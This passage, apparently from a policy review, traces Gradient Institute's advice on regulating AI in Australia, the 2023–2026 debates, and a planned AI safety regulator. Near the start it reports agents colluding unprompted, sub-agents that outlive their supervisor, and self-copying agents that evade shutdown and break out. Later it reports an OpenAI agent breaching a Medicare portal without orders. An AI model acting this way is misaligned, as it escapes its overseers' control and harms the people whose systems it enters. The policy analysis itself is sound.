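The incidents also show a gap in the method's first step, since an organisation can analyse a multi-agent system only if it knows it has one. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting* links to an explainer on recent cases at AI labs, where agents that were each meant to work alone began working together without being told to. A company that had planned only for the connections it designed would have missed these interactions.

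The 2026 report comes closer to such cases. Reid and colleagues discuss covert collusion, sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops, and agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown. They also discuss agents that leave the environment their owner controls, but they define this as something an outsider induces, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out on their own. Two of their controls would apply directly: having testers play the agent and try to escape, and setting hard limits on how much an agent can do.

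The authors accept that the companies using AI cannot fully solve the problem of self-copying agents, and leave part of it to AI labs and safety researchers. They do not discuss the OpenAI incidents, probably because their report came out only three weeks after the company accepted responsibility for them.

### Testing what models can do

Gradient Institute also does some of this testing itself. It has taken part in joint exercises with other countries' AI safety institutes, in which national teams test agents and compare their methods. It is also working with the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks develop during training, on ways to detect the capabilities of AI models. This matters for Gradient Institute's work on agents because ordinary tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. Published results from the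 project are hard to find.

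## What it advised Australian governments and what followed

In July 2023, DISR was asking how Australia should regulate AI. The difficulty of ruling out a dangerous ability was already central to Gradient Institute's advice. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) replied for the institute in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* that the department had overlooked one kind of risk and was proposing the wrong treatment for another.

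### Two kinds of risk

Application risk comes from using AI for a particular purpose. A bank's fraud detector may block honest customers' cards, for example, but it can't recommend a dangerous diet. Someone who knows how the bank uses the detector can work out most of what might go wrong.

Development risk is already present once a developer has made a model, whatever people later use it for. It comes from frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous to public safety. McCalman and colleagues reason as follows:

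1. Developers improve models largely by training them with more computing power. New abilities appear as a by-product, and nobody can predict which ones.
2. Some of these abilities may be dangerous, such as helping people to make chemical weapons or attack computer systems.
3. Testers can miss a dangerous ability, because they cannot try every possible prompt.
4. If the ability is there, someone may eventually trigger it, by accident or on purpose.
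5. The only way to guarantee safety is therefore to deal with the danger during development.

The paper considers one possible solution, letting people use only prompts that testers have already checked. But the model would then be little more than a table of stored answers and not worth building. The paper also says that abilities emerge "suddenly", but its argument requires only that developers can't list everything a model can do.

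### What the institute wanted instead of risk tiers

DISR's discussion paper had outlined a system of risk tiers. Each use of AI would go into a tier according to its likely impact, and each tier would have a fixed list of controls.

McCalman and colleagues objected that risk has more than one dimension, and that a control works only against particular risks. A hiring tool and a program that reads X-rays might both be called high-risk. Telling people that AI was involved may help a rejected job applicant complain, but it won't help the X-ray program spot a tumour. A fixed list of controls would make some companies pay for useless ones and leave other risks untreated. Companies might also redesign their software to fall outside the legal definition of AI.

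The institute preferred that the government address harms from AI through existing laws, such as privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law, and industry-specific rules. It proposed that the government update these where AI had created a gap, and that a new body with technical expertise help the regulators.

Under the proposal, frontier models would have their own rules. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines do. Because the harm could cross borders, Australia would lead work on international safety standards and then enforce compatible standards at home.

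The burden of proof is the weakest part of the proposal. McCalman and colleagues wanted developers to show that their models "pose no danger to public safety", but they had just argued that no test can guarantee this. Taken literally, the rule would ban every frontier model, which they said they did not want. Medicines regulators avoid this problem by weighing benefits against side effects. McCalman and colleagues left the hardest question, where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable models, to future standards.

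### The mandatory guardrails

In 2024 the federal government appointed Simpson-Young to a temporary AI Expert Group, which advised DISR on compulsory rules for high-risk AI. The group had 12 members, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*. Besides Simpson-Young, they included two of the institute's outside experts, Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall, who had contributed to the 2023 submission.

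The proposal came out that September as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). It contained ten guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings, and three ways to make them law:

- amend existing laws one area at a time;
- pass a framework law with common definitions, and amend other laws to match;
- pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

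Some of this matched the institute's position. The guardrails would apply to developers before the public used their systems, and DISR proposed to cover general-purpose models as well as particular uses. The department also noted that Australia had few rules for developing AI, unlike for gene or nuclear technology. The institute had compared AI with both a year earlier, although these comparisons are common.

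The single list of guardrails matched the institute's advice less well, because it resembled the fixed controls the institute had criticised. The two only partly conflicted, since a company can adapt a broad duty such as testing to its own risks. Gradient Institute said it had contributed expertise to the proposal. But DISR also drew on earlier consultations and other parts of government, so it is hard to attribute any passage to Simpson-Young.

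According to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024), DISR had published 275 responses by 17 October 2024. Many bodies wanted broader rules than the institute did. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) called for an AI Act, an AI commissioner, and lists of high-, medium- and low-risk activities. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) also favoured an AI Act.

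Per Capita, a think tank, wanted lists to give companies certainty. This is an advantage over the institute's approach, because a small company may find it easier to look up its product in a list than to work out how five existing laws apply. But the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, pointed out in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that a list can mislead companies once it is out of date.

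The commission agreed with Gradient Institute that existing law should come first, and it rejected an AI Act. It also wanted regulators to compare AI with the realistic alternative, for instance by judging a self-driving car against a competent human driver instead of expecting no accidents.

The commission and the institute disagreed about general-purpose models. The commission preferred to "wait and see", because rules based on unknown harms would probably be useless or too strict. The institute argued for acting early because the harms were unknown. Waiting makes sense for reversible harms, such as a bank overcharging a customer it can later refund, but much less sense when the possible harm is a pandemic. The commission had a stronger case when it warned against rules unique to Australia, which imports much of its technology. The institute's answer was international standards, which Australia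 cannot create alone.

Regulators may also be too busy, or know too little about AI, to use existing law, a problem DISR raised in its proposal. The commission proposed funding regulators properly, while the institute wanted them to share a central body of experts.

### A softer position in 2025

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. It wanted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. Gradient Institute replied a month later in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025).

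In its reply, the institute argued that the principles in the commission's recommendations would still make sense if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. It saw this as a problem because the most advanced AI differs from ordinary technology. Its abilities change at an unpredictable pace, people use one model for many purposes, and even its developers understand little about how it works. A review of one use at a time could be out of date before it was finished.

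Despite this criticism, the institute did not ask the government to go ahead with the guardrails. It wrote that the most urgent step was to fund a national body to study AI, "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". In 2023 it had wanted rules for frontier developers "urgently". The 2025 submission does not repeat the demand that developers prove their models safe.

The institute had told the commission that gathering evidence before making rules is safe only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime, and the same objection could be made to its new position. The institute could reply that its proposed body would help the government intervene quickly. It could also reply that it was postponing only "broad" rules and that narrow ones for frontier models were still possible, though it did not propose any.

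### The campaign for an AI Safety Institute

Gradient Institute counts the 2025 submission among four it made to DISR, the Treasury and the Productivity Commission in its campaign for a national body. It also wrote a paper with Good Ancestors, a policy organisation, and the two presented their case to DISR in person. For the international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, it prepared a separate paper with recommendations for Australia.

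Many others also wanted an AI safety institute. Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, called for one when he gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2024, as Medianet (2024) reported. The federal MP Kate Chaney published a discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case to the Treasury, arguing that Australians would adopt AI faster if they trusted it and that Australia could sell safety testing abroad.

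A safety institute also had a political advantage over an AI Act, according to The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, by the chief executive of Good Ancestors. An institute carried no risk of provoking the United States, but an Act might, because an association representing Google, Meta and other technology companies had complained to President Trump about Australia's plans for high-risk AI.

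The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. A week later it released its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws. The guardrails never became law. In its response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) described its approach to regulation without mentioning them.

The new body tests models, advises ministers and regulators, and works with similar bodies overseas. Its initial funding is about $7.5 million a year. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, asked whether this was enough. Singapore's equivalent has about $11 million a year, Canada's has about $50 million over five years, and Britain allocated about $460 million to its own in a single spending review.

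In 2023 Gradient Institute suggested that a national body might also enforce the rules for frontier models. The government decided against this, saying in April 2026 that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". Seven months later it announced that it would create one.

### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The direct harm was minor, and the information the agent took has since become public. Nobody appears to have ordered the intrusion, according to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*.

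Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the government's response on 10 November. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the main measures are a regulator for AI safety and compulsory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure during development and after release, and report serious incidents quickly. They would also have to publish safety plans and let outsiders test their systems, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would do the testing, and the regulator could impose large fines.

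None of this is law yet. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach, but some only ask officials to consider a change. One example is a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The published review sets no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

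The breach supports the institute's 2023 argument that existing law would not be enough. Rules about how hospitals or health agencies use AI would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agent came from outside those organisations. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

It also suggests the 2023 proposal was too narrow. The institute wanted developers to prove that a model would be safe if released. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a check before release would have come too late. The government's plan for security during development addresses this risk more directly.

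Gradient Institute does not seem to have published a response to the planned regulator or any formal submission in 2026. It has advertised a public event with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on what it would take to trust a claim that an AI system is safe. The new regulator will need an answer to this question, which is close to the one the institute left open in 2023.

The table compares the 2023 recommendations with the situation in early December 2026.

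| Recommendation in 2023 | What exists now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing laws to AI and update them where needed | Criminal law covers AI-made sexual images shared without consent. From 10 December, privacy policies must explain certain automated decisions. A duty of care for online platforms is still to come. | Partly law |
| Create a technical body to help regulators and advise government | The Australian AI Safety Institute | Operating |
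| Develop safety standards for frontier models, and ways to check compliance, that other countries can use | The AI Safety Institute tests models and joins international testing exercises. The national standards are still to come. | Begun |
| Lead international coordination, perhaps through a United Nations resolution | Australia is a founding member of an international network for measuring and testing advanced AI. | Taking part |
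| Enforce national standards for frontier models | The government has announced a regulator, fines and incident reporting. | Promised |

### How much influence the institute had

Gradient Institute says in its impact report that it shaped 80 per cent of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry. A footnote defines this as the share of DISR's guides from 2019 to 2025 that were "co-written or influenced" by the institute. It doesn't list the guides, give their number, or separate those the institute helped to write from those it only influenced. The guides are voluntary, so the figure doesn't measure influence on legislation.

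The evidence of the institute's influence is strongest for documents it helped write. It wrote the 2023 report on applying the government's AI ethics principles and helped write the Guidance for AI Adoption. Australia's federal, state and territory governments later drew on the 2023 report in a joint framework for their own use of AI, according to Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government*. The institute's part in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard is less clear, because its *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* says only that its team "had input".

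Gradient Institute's influence on the creation of the AI Safety Institute is harder to judge. It proposed a national technical body early, and the government created one with similar tasks. But Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) traces the campaign back to 2023, and other countries already had such bodies. The government may also have liked an option that cost little and imposed no rules on American companies. Gradient Institute acknowledges that many organisations contributed. It was probably one of several that helped, but there is no good evidence that the government would have decided differently without it.

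The institute's advice had even less influence on the planned regulator. The regulator is the closest match to what the institute wanted in 2023, but the government announced it only after the Medicare breach and presented it as a response. By then the institute had spent at least a year putting research ahead of broad regulation. If its campaign helped to create the AI Safety Institute, Gradient can claim some indirect credit for the regulator, because the government now has a body to do the testing.

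Beyond federal policy, the institute's staff sit on the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee and on Standards Australia's AI committees, and they contribute to international standards through ISO and IEC. They also joined two working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one on assessing risks and the other on technical ways to reduce them. The European work is especially relevant to the 2023 submission because the code is for the companies that develop these models. Gradient Institute says it "helped shape" such standards and codes, but it does not identify a clause that changed because of its advice.
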